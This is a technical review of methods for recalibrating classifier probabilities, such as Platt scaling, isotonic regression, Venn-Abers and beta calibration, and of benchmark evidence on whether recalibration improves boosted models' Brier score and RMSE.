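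Lin and colleagues also found that Platt's published code was numerically unstable. It computes 1-p by subtraction, which can round to zero when p is close to 1, and then takes the logarithm of the result. On one dataset, it averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and sometimes returned a poor sigmoid, while their rewritten version had no overflow errors.

The targets aren't quite 1 and 0. With N+ positive and N- negative calibration cases, Platt scaling uses

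- (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) for each positive case
- 1/(N- + 2) for each negative case

With three positive and two negative cases, the targets are 0.8 and 0.25. With 250 of each, as in the two examples, they are 0.996 and 0.004. The formula is Laplace's rule for estimating the probability of something that has happened n times in n trials. The softened targets matter most when the outputs happen to separate a small calibration set, because they keep A finite. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper sigmoid would always have a lower log-loss on such a set, so A would grow without limit, much as F does in boosting.

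*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that the sigmoid is exactly right if the outputs are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both. If the classes are also equally common, means of 0.7 and 0.3 with a variance of 0.05 give A = -8 and B = 4, where -A is the distance between the means divided by the variance. Other distributions can also lead to a sigmoid, so Platt scaling doesn't require normal outputs.

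In the S-shaped example, Platt scaling gives A = -7.8 and B = 3.9, close to the -8 and 4 that logistic correction would use. In the inverted example, it can't fit the curve because the outputs 0.9 and 0.99 are so close together that any sigmoid fitting the rest of the curve has to give them similar probabilities, here 0.81 and 0.86. It still helps, reducing the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.012 to 0.003.

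### Platt scaling on probabilities and on log-odds

Platt scaling can make a calibrated model worse. The right calibrator for such a model would return its predicted probability s unchanged, but Platt scaling can't do this for any choice of A and B. The log-odds of Platt's output are -(As+B), a straight line in s, whereas the log-odds of s rise without limit as s approaches 1.

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 to equal numbers of cases. With a large calibration set, Platt scaling changes 0.9 to 0.93 and 0.99 to 0.96. The cases originally at 0.99 still have a 1% chance of being negative, but their new probability implies a 4% chance.

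Platt scaling can also make probabilities worse on real data. Kull and colleagues applied it to the probabilities of boosted stumps on a satellite-image dataset, and log-loss rose from 0.041 to 0.053. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that its sigmoid pushed the predictions of well-calibrated neural networks away from 0 and 1.

The remedy is to apply the sigmoid to the log-odds of s, L = ln(s/(1-s)):

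p = 1/(1+exp(-(αL+β)))

When the slope α is 1 and the intercept β is 0, this returns s exactly. Fitting it is the same as running the logistic regression that measures the calibration slope and keeping its predictions, except that the targets are softened. In the inverted example, the fitted slope is about 0.5, which undoes the doubling of the log-odds.

Log-odds aren't always the better input for Platt scaling. The original version suits the normalised vote f exactly when F is half the log-odds. In the S-shaped example, converting f to log-odds first gives 0.80 and 0.97 instead of 0.83 and 0.96. For the probabilities of a log-loss model, log-odds make more sense as the input.

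Scikit-learn fits its sigmoid to the output of either `decision_function` or `predict_proba`. For a boosted model trained with log loss, `decision_function` usually returns log-odds and `predict_proba` returns probabilities, so users can't tell from the `sigmoid` setting alone which of the two the sigmoid was fitted to.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the model's output rises. Among all the functions that satisfy this, it picks the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration set. The usual way to find it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

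1. Sort the calibration cases by output and start with each case's label as its value.
2. Find two neighbouring groups in which the value on the left is higher than the value on the right.
3. Merge them and give every case in the merged group the average label.
4. Repeat until no such pair remains.

Suppose five cases, sorted from lowest to highest output, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with their mean, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decreases, so the algorithm stops.

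Each value is the fraction of positives in its group, so the result is perfectly calibrated on the calibration set. The method can fit an S, an inverted S or any other rising curve. In both examples above, the observed frequencies already rise with s, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged, including their sampling errors. With 100 cases, an observed frequency of 83% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a group of ten cases can easily be off by 15 points.

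In the five-case example, the second and third cases had different outputs but now have the same probability. If the model's ranking of such cases was informative, merging them increases refinement error. It can also change ranking measures such as the area under the ROC curve. Centred isotonic regression, a variant that Berta and colleagues describe in *CalArena*, reduces this problem. It assigns each group's probability to the group's average output and draws straight lines between these points. If the first three outputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability 0.5 is assigned to an output of 0.45, and the second case gets a probability of 0.4.

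Isotonic regression's probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are a more serious problem. If the case with the lowest output is negative, isotonic regression gives it a probability of 0, even if that case is the only evidence. Log-loss then becomes infinite if even one new case in the same output range is positive. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that isotonic regression raised average log-loss on binary problems even though it lowered the average Brier score.

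### Venn-Abers predictors

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a method that keeps isotonic regression but takes account of how much one extra case could change it. For a new case with output s, it works as follows:

1. Add the case to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression and record the value at s as p₀.
2. Add it with the label 1 instead, fit again and record the value as p₁.
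3. Merge the two into p = p₁/(1-p₀+p₁).

Suppose a new case falls between the third and fourth of the same five labels. If its label is 0, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Isotonic regression averages the second, third and fourth values, so p₀ is 1/3. If its label is 1, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and p₁ is 1. The merged probability is 1/(1 - 1/3 + 1) = 0.6.

Ordinary isotonic regression would give a new case above all five a probability of 1. Here the two fits give p₀ = 2/3 and p₁ = 1, so the merged probability is 0.75. The merged probability can never be exactly 0 or 1, because one fit always includes the new case as a negative and the other as a positive.

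If the new case is positive, p₁ would have been the better prediction, and if it is negative, p₀ would have been. The merging formula combines them into a probability whose log-loss exceeds that of the better prediction by the same amount either way. In the first example, the log-loss of 0.6 is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 higher than that of p₁ if the case is positive, and ln(0.667/0.4) = 0.51 higher than that of p₀ if it is negative.

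Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without validity guarantees*, proved that one of the two values is always perfectly calibrated if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. That value is p₁ if the new case turns out positive and p₀ if it turns out negative, so nobody can tell which to use until the outcome is known. The merged probability has no such guarantee, although a cross-validated version consistently beat Platt scaling and isotonic regression in their experiments.

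The interval from p₀ to p₁ can miss the true probability, although Manokhin and Grønhaug describe it as guaranteed to contain it. Vovk and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that guarantee. If 100 calibration cases all have the same output and a true probability of 0.5, and 55 of them are positive, p₀ is 55/101 = 0.545 and p₁ is 56/101 = 0.554, so the interval is narrow and misses 0.5. Its width shows how much one extra label changes the estimate, which is much less than the sampling error of the whole calibration set. As that set grows, the interval shrinks to a point, according to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), so the method gradually becomes ordinary isotonic regression.

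### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues wanted a calibrator with few parameters that could also fit an inverted S. They replaced the normal distributions behind Platt's sigmoid with beta distributions, which suit outputs between 0 and 1. The resulting formula is

p = 1/(1+exp(-(a ln(s) - b ln(1-s) + c)))

or, in terms of odds,

p/(1-p) = exp(c) × s^a/(1-s)^b

The parameters a and b can't be negative, so p never falls as s rises. Fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression with two features, ln(s) and -ln(1-s).

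If a and b are equal, the formula multiplies the log-odds of s by a and adds c, so it is the same as Platt scaling on log-odds. The value of a then determines the shape when c = 0:

| a = b | Shape of the curve | Result for s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | 0.988 |
| 1 | diagonal (s unchanged) | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | inverted S | 0.75 |

Unequal values of a and b allow for different errors at the two ends. When s is close to 0, ln(1-s) is almost zero, so a controls the curve, and when s is close to 1, b controls it.

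Kull and colleagues describe a case that beta calibration corrects exactly. Suppose a naive Bayes model receives k copies of one perfectly calibrated feature and treats them as independent evidence. Its log-odds are k times the correct value, and beta calibration with a = b = 1/k and c = 0 recovers the right probability. With k = 2, the uncalibrated model turns a true probability of 0.75 into 0.9, as in the inverted example in the first table. Beta calibration fits the S-shaped example less closely, but its largest error there is only 0.03.

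The tests of beta calibration covered 41 datasets and included boosted stumps among the classifiers. The stumps' probabilities tended towards 0 and 1 with logistic correction and towards 0.5 with scikit-learn's AdaBoost, as expected from the two formulas. Beta calibration did significantly better than Platt scaling on the overconfident logistic version, by both log-loss and Brier score, and about as well on the underconfident scikit-learn version.

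The overconfident stumps seem to conflict with the 2005 result that logistic correction works well on stumps. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference. The 2005 experiments used 4,000 training cases, whereas with a few hundred cases and many features, even stumps can come close to separating the training set. On a sonar dataset with 208 cases and 60 features, beta calibration cut log-loss from 0.94 to 0.40, so the original probabilities were badly wrong. On a spam dataset with 4,601 cases, log-loss was 0.162 both before and after calibration.

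Isotonic regression did poorly on the overconfident stumps. Its average rank by log-loss among the four options was 3.12, compared with 3.20 for no calibration, 2.41 for Platt scaling and 1.27 for beta calibration.

### Temperature, quadratic and spline calibration

Several calibrators are logistic regressions on functions of s and differ only in their formula for the log-odds of the new probability.

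| Method | New log-odds | Values that leave s unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L/T | T = 1 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | αL + β | α = 1, β = 0 |
| Quadratic scaling | γL² + αL + β | γ = 0, α = 1, β = 0 |
| Beta calibration | a ln(s) - b ln(1-s) + c | a = b = 1, c = 0 |

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, so it needs very little data. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 corrects underconfidence. It leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a model that predicts 0.5 for cases when only 30% of them are positive. With several classes, it divides every class's score by the same T, which never changes the predicted class.

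Quadratic scaling can bend the curve differently at the two ends. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta and colleagues derive it by assuming that the log-odds are normally distributed within each class but with different variances. If the variances are equal, γ is zero and the method reduces to Platt scaling on log-odds. The squared term can also reverse the ranking. With γ = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 0, the curve falls until L = -5 and then rises, so a case with L = -10 moves from a probability of 0.00005 to 0.5.

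An output of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so software has to cap the log-odds before fitting any of these formulas. Berta and colleagues cap them at about ±90.

Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, uses a smoothing spline, a flexible curve with a penalty for bending. The fit minimises the loss on the calibration set plus λ times the integral of the curve's squared second derivative. The curve follows the noise when λ is near zero and is almost straight when λ is very large. Lucena found that transforming an overconfident model's outputs before fitting the spline can help.

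All these methods use only the model's output, so they can't correct the error when two groups of cases have the same output but different true frequencies. Probability calibration trees can, because they also split the cases by their features.

### Why the calibrator needs its own data

A boosted model fits its training cases much better than new ones. In the extreme case, every negative training case has a lower output than every positive one. Isotonic regression fitted on those cases gives 0 to everything below the gap and 1 to everything above it. If the gap is at f = 0.5, new cases with f = 0.7 all get a probability of 1, even if only 83% of them are positive. Platt scaling has the same problem because its sigmoid becomes far too steep. Even when the two groups' outputs overlap, a calibrator fitted on training data returns probabilities too close to 0 and 1, according to scikit-learn.

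The simplest solution is to set some cases aside for calibration. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods, they trained each model on 4,000 cases and calibrated it on another 1,000. But the model can't learn from the cases set aside, which is a serious drawback when data is scarce.

Cross-validation lets every case serve both purposes. For their comparison of corrections for stumps and full trees, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used three parts:

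1. Split the data into three parts.
2. Train a model on two parts and record its outputs for the third.
3. Repeat until each part has been left out once.
4. Fit one calibrator to all the recorded outputs.

One can then train a final model on all the data and apply the calibrator to its outputs. This assumes that a given output corresponds to the same probability in the final model as in the three partial ones. That may not hold for the normalised vote f, because the steepness of its reliability curve depends on the total alpha, which can vary between training runs.

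Scikit-learn offers this procedure with `ensemble=False`. By default, it instead keeps each partial model with its own calibrator and averages their probabilities. Each calibrator is then applied to the model it was fitted for, but prediction requires running all the models. Each part must also contain enough cases of every class, which can be difficult when positives are rare.

### How many calibration cases are enough

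Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how the squared error of calibrated predictions depends on the size of the calibration set. They repeatedly doubled the size from 32 cases to 8,192, ran ten trials for each of their eight problems and averaged the results.

Calibration improved boosted trees even with very small calibration sets, because their uncorrected votes were so far off that even a roughly fitted sigmoid was better. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression on small sets because it has only two parameters, its sigmoid suits the S-shaped miscalibration, and its softened targets limit overfitting.

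Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's two 2005 papers give different points at which this advantage ends. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* puts the crossover for boosted trees at about 2,000 calibration cases. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* puts it at about 1,000, and at between 200 and 1,000 across nine learning methods. The second paper describes the two calibrators as virtually indistinguishable for boosted trees on larger sets, so the exact crossover is hard to locate and makes little practical difference. Scikit-learn's guide recommends isotonic regression only above roughly 1,000 cases.

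These numbers apply to uncorrected AdaBoost votes, which have a large calibration error. Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression had little calibration error to begin with, so neither calibrator helped them much even with thousands of cases, and both made their predictions worse when the calibration set was small.

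## The case that recalibration lowers RMSE for boosted models

The clearest evidence that recalibration makes a boosted model's probabilities more accurate is still Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison of ten learning methods. Calibration lowered the squared error of boosted stumps by about 14% and that of boosted trees by about 13%, and boosted trees then had the best probabilities of all ten methods. Two sets of experiments from 2017 cover many more datasets, but they start from different boosted models, and one has no uncalibrated baseline.

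### The 2005 comparison of ten methods

The comparison used the same eight problems as the experiment on stumps and full trees. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used 4,000 cases to train many versions of each method, including ten styles of decision tree, SVMs with many kernels and neural networks of many sizes. They used another 1,000 cases both to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression and to choose the best version of each method. They then measured squared error and log-loss on the large test sets, with five trials per problem.

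Before calibration, random forests, neural networks and bagged trees gave the best probabilities. After calibration, boosted trees came first on both measures, followed by SVMs and random forests. Neither calibrator can improve a model's ranking of the cases, so boosted trees must have separated the classes well from the start, but calibration error hid this.

Calibration also greatly improved SVMs and naive Bayes, but it mattered much less for the other methods. The gain for boosted models varied between problems. In Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's experiment on boosted stumps and full trees, Platt scaling lowered log-loss on all eight problems for both kinds of model. For full trees, the reduction ranged from 5% on SLAC, the particle-physics problem, to 63% on LETTER.P2. The two classes in SLAC overlap heavily, so most of the error there is refinement error, which no calibrator can remove.

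The two researchers chose the best version separately for each treatment, so the 13% gain for boosted trees comes from calibrating every candidate and then choosing among them. Someone who has already chosen the model with the best uncorrected probabilities will probably gain less by recalibrating it.

The size of the gain also depends on the uncorrected baseline, which for boosted models was the normalised vote f. Logistic correction gives stumps most of the same improvement without a calibrator, so the evidence for fitting one is much stronger for full trees.

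### Brier score or RMSE

The two 2005 papers call their measure "squared error", which normally means the Brier score. But the vertical axis in the ten-method comparison runs from 0.26 to 0.38, and predicting 0.5 for every case gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the axis showed Brier scores, all ten methods would score worse than that constant prediction, even after calibration.

The numbers are plausible as RMSE. A model that always predicts the share of positive cases would average a Brier score of 0.17 and an RMSE of 0.40 over the eight problems. The axis ends at 0.38, just below 0.40, as expected for models that have learned something.

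A later paper from the same group supports this reading. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008) call one of their measures "squared error (RMS)", and their results show that they took the square root. In one of their tasks, predicting who will donate money, 5% of the cases are positive. The median score is 0.781 on a reversed scale where higher is better, so the error is 0.219. Predicting 5% for everyone gives an RMSE of 0.218 but a Brier score of 0.048.

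The 14% and 13% are therefore almost certainly reductions in RMSE. A 14% drop in RMSE is equivalent to a 26% drop in the Brier score, because 0.86² = 0.74, and a 13% drop is equivalent to a 24% drop. Log-loss fell by about 23% for stumps and 21% for full trees. Correcting underconfidence typically reduces the Brier score and log-loss by similar percentages, and underconfidence is consistent with the S-shaped curves of f.

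Caruana and colleagues tried both calibrators again on eleven problems with 761 to 685,569 features. For each model they chose isotonic regression, Platt scaling or no calibration, whichever did best on a validation set, and on most problems that was isotonic regression. This is weaker support for recalibration than it seems, because they apparently fitted the calibrators on the same validation sets. Isotonic regression can't have a higher RMSE than no calibration on the cases used to fit it, whether or not it helps on new ones.

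### Beta calibration on 41 datasets

Kull and colleagues tested AdaBoost with 200 stumps on 41 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. The datasets range from 96 to 101,500 cases. In datasets with more than two classes, the task was to distinguish the largest class from the rest.

The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. Within each training set, they trained three models, each on two thirds of the cases, calibrated each model on the remaining third, and averaged the three calibrated probabilities. Averaging models can itself lower the error, so some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than calibration.

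The results for stumps with logistic correction include the uncalibrated model's log-loss on every dataset. Beta calibration had the best average rank and no calibration had the worst, but dataset size had a strong effect that is not visible in the averages. The table shows the number of datasets on which each calibrator had a lower log-loss than no calibration.

| Cases in the dataset | Datasets | Beta calibration better | Platt scaling better | Isotonic regression better |
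|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 800 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 800 to 4,000 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| More than 4,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| **All** | **41** | **40** | **27** | **23** |

On small datasets, the stumps overfitted and almost any calibrator helped. On four of these datasets, the uncalibrated log-loss was above 0.693, so predicting 0.5 for every case would have been better. One was a hepatitis dataset with 155 cases, where beta calibration lowered log-loss from 0.805 to 0.392.

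Platt scaling made log-loss worse on nine of the ten datasets with more than 4,000 cases. The exception was a mushroom dataset, where log-loss was practically zero with or without it. With that much data, logistic correction already gives stumps nearly the right probabilities, which Platt scaling can't leave unchanged. Beta calibration, which can, lowered log-loss on all ten datasets, but never by more than about 0.004.

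The counts don't apply directly to RMSE, because overconfidence raises log-loss much more than RMSE. By Brier score, beta calibration was still significantly better than Platt scaling on these stumps but only comparable to isotonic regression. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that isotonic regression was slightly but not significantly ahead of beta calibration by Brier score. The likely reason is that each method does best on the measure it minimises, which is log-loss for beta calibration and squared error for isotonic regression.

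### How calibration trees work

A probability calibration tree can correct two cases with the same output differently if their features differ. Leathart and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Divide the training data into five parts, and record the boosted model's outputs for each part after training it on the other four.
2. Grow a decision tree on the original features with C4.5, and stop splitting when a node has fewer than 15 cases.
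3. At every node, fit a logistic regression from the model's log-odds to the class. Each node starts from the regression of the node above it and refines it on its own cases.
4. Prune the tree, using cross-validation to find the size with the lowest RMSE.

A new case passes down the tree according to its features until it reaches a leaf, where that leaf's own regression converts the model's output into a probability, as in Platt scaling. If pruning removes every split, the result is ordinary Platt scaling on log-odds, so Leathart and colleagues expected the method to match or beat Platt scaling everywhere.

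In one example, they calibrated an SVM on a simulated dataset with ten yes/no features, and the resulting tree splits on two of them and has three leaves. For a case with an SVM output of 2.389, one leaf gives a probability of 0.92, while the formulas in the other two would give 0.97 and 0.09. The formula that gives 0.09 has a negative slope, so a higher SVM output means a lower probability, a relationship that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression could produce.

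### RMSE on 32 datasets

Leathart and colleagues compared calibration trees with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 32 UCI datasets, 14 of which have two classes. The smallest has 226 cases and the largest 78,095. They averaged each RMSE over ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation and fitted the calibrators without using the test cases. To make the comparison fair, they also gave Platt scaling the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

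One experiment used LogitBoost to boost 100 stumps, and another used it to boost 100 trees with at most three levels of splits. The table counts a win for each dataset on which the calibration tree's RMSE was significantly lower, a loss where it was significantly higher, and a draw otherwise.

| Boosted model | Calibration tree compared with | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Platt scaling | 11 | 21 | 0 |
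| Stumps | isotonic regression | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Trees | Platt scaling | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Trees | isotonic regression | 7 | 25 | 0 |

Calibration trees are therefore a safe replacement for the two standard methods on data like these, although they made no clear difference on most datasets. When the calibration tree and Platt scaling tied, their RMSEs were usually almost identical. Leathart and colleagues suggest that pruning had probably removed all the splits in those cases.

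Where it won, the calibration tree could win by a wide margin. Three of the datasets show the range of results for stumps:

| Dataset | Boosted model | Calibration tree | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | stumps | 0.085 | 0.157 | 0.153 |
| kr-vs-kp | trees | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| sick (thyroid disease) | stumps | 0.102 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| sick | trees | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
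| spambase (spam email) | stumps | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| spambase | trees | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

### The missing baseline

These results don't show that recalibration lowers RMSE, because the tables don't include the uncalibrated models. On spambase, for example, the stumps have an RMSE of about 0.20 with each of the three calibrators. Without calibration, their RMSE could have been 0.25, which would mean every calibrator helped a great deal, or 0.20, which would mean none had any effect. It could even have been slightly lower than with any of the calibrators. The tables only rank the calibrators against each other, and that ranking would be the same in all three cases.

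For boosted stumps, the RMSEs after Platt scaling and isotonic regression are within 0.004 of each other on 30 of the 32 datasets. This agreement doesn't show that recalibration lowers RMSE. Both methods could have corrected the same large error, or there could have been little error to correct.

Leathart and colleagues chose boosted models because they expected them to be badly calibrated, citing the S-shaped curves published in 2005. But those curves came from AdaBoost's normalised vote. Leathart and colleagues used LogitBoost, and there is no particular reason to expect the same curves from it. After 100 rounds, LogitBoost might be overconfident, underconfident or close to calibrated. The paper's reliability diagrams can't show which, because they are all for naive Bayes.

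### Recalibration or a second classifier

The largest wins also may not come from correcting probabilities at all, because the calibration tree sees the original features and can separate cases that the boosted model could not. Leathart and colleagues describe an extreme example, a classifier that predicts the overall class shares for every case. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot improve this constant output, but a calibration tree fitted to it becomes an ordinary decision tree, so the improvement comes entirely from a new classifier.

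A calibration tree can be especially useful for boosted stumps because it can fit interactions between features, which stumps can't. Each of its leaves depends on a combination of features. On kr-vs-kp, boosted stumps calibrated with isotonic regression have an RMSE of 0.153, or a Brier score of 0.023. Isotonic regression can straighten any rising reliability curve, so most of the remaining error should be refinement error. The calibration tree lowers the Brier score to 0.007, which would be hard to do without separating cases that the stumps had scored alike.

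The results for boosted trees support the same conclusion. Trees with three levels of splits can fit interactions themselves, and the calibration tree's advantage disappears completely on kr-vs-kp and sick. On stumps, the calibration tree beat Platt scaling on eleven of the 32 datasets, mostly where deeper trees would have helped anyway. With Platt scaling, boosted trees had a lower RMSE than stumps on nine of those eleven datasets, compared with eleven of the other 21.

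On the sick dataset, three models of very different quality also had almost the same RMSE after recalibration with a calibration tree. With Platt scaling, RMSE was 0.184 for naive Bayes, 0.167 for an SVM and 0.133 for boosted stumps. With a calibration tree, it was 0.100, 0.102 and 0.102, so the tree must have been doing much of the classification.

Overfitting is a more plausible explanation than interactions for most of the calibration tree's wins on boosted trees, which could already fit interactions. On six of the nine datasets where the calibration tree beat Platt scaling, boosted trees had a higher RMSE than boosted stumps when both used Platt scaling, so the extra depth had made the predictions worse. On one of the six, a credit-rating dataset with 690 cases, Platt scaling gave an RMSE of 0.329 for stumps and 0.349 for trees, and the calibration tree lowered the RMSE for trees to 0.319.

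For someone who only wants a lower RMSE, it doesn't matter whether the improvement comes from calibration or from better classification. But changing the boosted model can sometimes lower RMSE more than adding a calibration tree. On led24, another of the six datasets, the calibration tree lowered the RMSE of boosted trees from 0.213 to 0.208, while boosted stumps with ordinary Platt scaling had an RMSE of 0.195.

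## The case that recalibration is unreliable for strong current models

Two benchmarks from 2026 include the uncalibrated models that Leathart and colleagues left out of their tables. In both, calibrators raise the Brier score on ordinary tabular datasets nearly as often as they lower it. The score still improves slightly on average, because the gains tend to be larger than the losses. Recalibration helps more when training has distorted the probabilities, for example by giving extra weight to a rare class.

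### Win rates on 104 datasets

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues used stored predictions from TabRepo, a public collection of results for tabular models. They covered 104 two-class datasets and eight kinds of model: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests, extra trees (a variant of random forests with more random splits), logistic regression and two neural networks. For each of the 832 dataset-model pairs, they chose the settings whose predictions ranked the validation cases best. They then fitted 19 calibrators to the validation predictions and compared Brier scores on separate test cases.

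Berta and colleagues rank 20 methods by win rate, counting leaving the predictions alone as one of them. A method's win rate on each pair is the share of the 19 other methods that it beats, and they average this over all 832 pairs.

The best calibrators had an average win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncalibrated models. All 19 opponents of an uncalibrated model are calibrators, so its 0.5 means that recalibration made the Brier score worse in about half of all combinations of calibrator, dataset and model. The 0.6 is harder to interpret because only one of a calibrator's 19 opponents is the uncalibrated model, so a calibrator can reach 0.6 mostly by beating other calibrators. Berta and colleagues conclude that no method consistently improved on the uncalibrated predictions.

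Many of these wins and losses could be due to chance. Suppose a model correctly predicts 0.3 for a large group of cases, and a calibrator replaces this with the share of positives among those cases in the calibration set. The new value is slightly wrong, but the share of positives in the test set also differs from 0.3 by chance. If the calibration set is about nine times as large as the test set, as in TabRepo, the new value gets the better Brier score about 45% of the time. So a win rate near 0.5 is roughly what we would expect if most of the models had little calibration error to correct.

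### Newer tabular models

The results were clearer for newer models. Berta and colleagues took 11 of the highest-rated models from TabArena, a more recent benchmark, giving 314 pairs on 30 binary datasets. Eight are foundation models, which learn from many other tables before they see the dataset. The other three are neural networks trained on each dataset separately. Spline, quadratic and beta calibration all had win rates above 0.7, while the uncalibrated models had win rates below 0.5.

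A strong model can therefore still benefit from recalibration. But Berta and colleagues left out models already in TabRepo, so this second group contains no XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost, and its more encouraging result doesn't apply directly to boosted trees.

The benchmark also included image classifiers, where the uncalibrated models had a win rate below 0.2. There were only 13 of these experiments, but the contrast suggests that the weak result on TabRepo comes from the models and datasets rather than from the benchmark being unable to detect improvements.

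### How large the changes are

Win rates count a tiny improvement the same as a large one, so the mean change in the Brier score is a useful supplement. An earlier paper, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, reports this change for the same 104 TabRepo datasets. Berta and colleagues ran 2,184 experiments, using seven of the eight models (all but extra trees) and three train-test splits. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

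| Calibrator | TabRepo, *CalArena* | TabRepo, earlier paper | Newer models, *CalArena* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | -0.0036 | -0.0034 | -0.0025 |
| Spline calibration | -0.0035 | not tested | -0.0022 |
| Beta calibration | -0.0034 | not tested | -0.0025 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | -0.0030 | -0.0026 | -0.0025 |
| Venn-Abers | -0.0028 | not tested | -0.0016 |
| Temperature scaling | -0.0024 | -0.0018 | -0.0014 |
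| Isotonic regression | -0.0023 | -0.0025 | -0.0015 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | -0.0016 | not tested | -0.0005 |
| Ten bins with equal counts | +0.0044 | not tested | +0.0030 |

The first two columns agree closely, but they are not independent evidence because they cover the same datasets and most of the same models. The figure of -0.0034 also appears in the earlier paper's results for a different calibrator, structured vector scaling, on datasets with more than two classes.

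These changes are small. If a model has a Brier score of 0.12, a reduction of 0.0036 lowers its RMSE by about 1.5%, from 0.346 to 0.341. In the 2005 comparison, calibration lowered the RMSE of boosted trees by about 13%.

The changes also vary widely across datasets. For quadratic scaling on TabRepo, the 95% interval for the mean change over 104 datasets runs from -0.0075 to +0.0003, which implies that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.02, more than five times the size of their mean. Every calibrator's interval includes zero, both on TabRepo and for the newer models.

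The best calibrators had higher win rates on the newer models than on the TabRepo models, but smaller mean gains. The gains on the newer models were evidently more consistent, while a few large improvements account for more of the TabRepo average.

The earlier paper is more favourable to recalibration when it ranks methods by log-loss. On that measure, quadratic scaling was significantly better than no calibration and every other method tested. The choice of software can also matter. One older implementation of temperature scaling raised the mean Brier score by 0.0063 because its fitting procedure didn't converge properly, while two others lowered it by 0.0018. The developers have since fixed the convergence fault.

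### Calibrators that made predictions worse

Platt scaling on probabilities, binning methods, and XGBoost used as a calibrator all had lower win rates on TabRepo than no calibration.

Platt scaling on probabilities makes an already calibrated model's probabilities somewhat worse. It still gave an improvement on average, so it must have helped considerably on some of the other pairs. Applying it to log-odds instead nearly doubled the mean gain.

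Among the binning methods, ten bins with equal counts had the worst mean result in *CalArena*. Fitting Platt scaling first and binning its output also raised the Brier score, by 0.0032 on TabRepo. Centred isotonic regression had a mean gain of 0.0030, compared with 0.0023 for the ordinary version, but both raised log-loss on TabRepo by an average of 0.16.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost can act as calibrators when trained on another model's probability as their only feature. Berta and colleagues limited the trees to three levels of splits and stopped training early, but dedicated calibrators usually did better. In a separate test on TabRepo, they limited an ordinary CatBoost calibrator's trees to three levels and required its output never to fall as the input probability rose. Each change helped, and the two together worked best. The relationship between a model's output and the true probability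 is usually simple, so a powerful learner mostly fits noise.

### No separate results for boosted trees

In *CalArena*'s tables, the rows labelled XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost show results for these libraries used as calibrators. The paper doesn't report separate results for each library's models when they are the ones being calibrated. Those models account for 312 of the 832 TabRepo pairs, so recalibration could consistently help one library and harm another without the average showing it.

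The earlier paper plots its results separately for each model but doesn't give the numbers. Berta and colleagues have released the predictions for every pair in *CalArena*, so anyone could calculate the results for boosted trees alone.

### Twenty-one classifiers with default settings

Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiment with 21 untuned classifiers provides some evidence about individual boosted models. They used TabArena's binary datasets, held back part of each training set for calibration, and measured the relative change in Brier score on separate test cases.

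| Calibrator | Mean change in Brier score | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | -4.14% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | -3.91% | 57.5% |
| Isotonic regression | -3.74% | 52.5% |

A 4.14% drop in the Brier score is equivalent to a drop of about 2.1% in RMSE. Platt scaling improved the mean Brier score, but by less than three of the other calibrators did. The fifth calibrator, Pearsonify, which is based on conformal prediction, made the mean score worse.

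Venn-Abers improved the mean even though 45.8% of cases did not improve, because the gains in the other cases outweighed any losses. If the 45.8% became 1% worse on average, the other 54.2% must have improved by about 8.5% on average to give the mean change of -4.14%.

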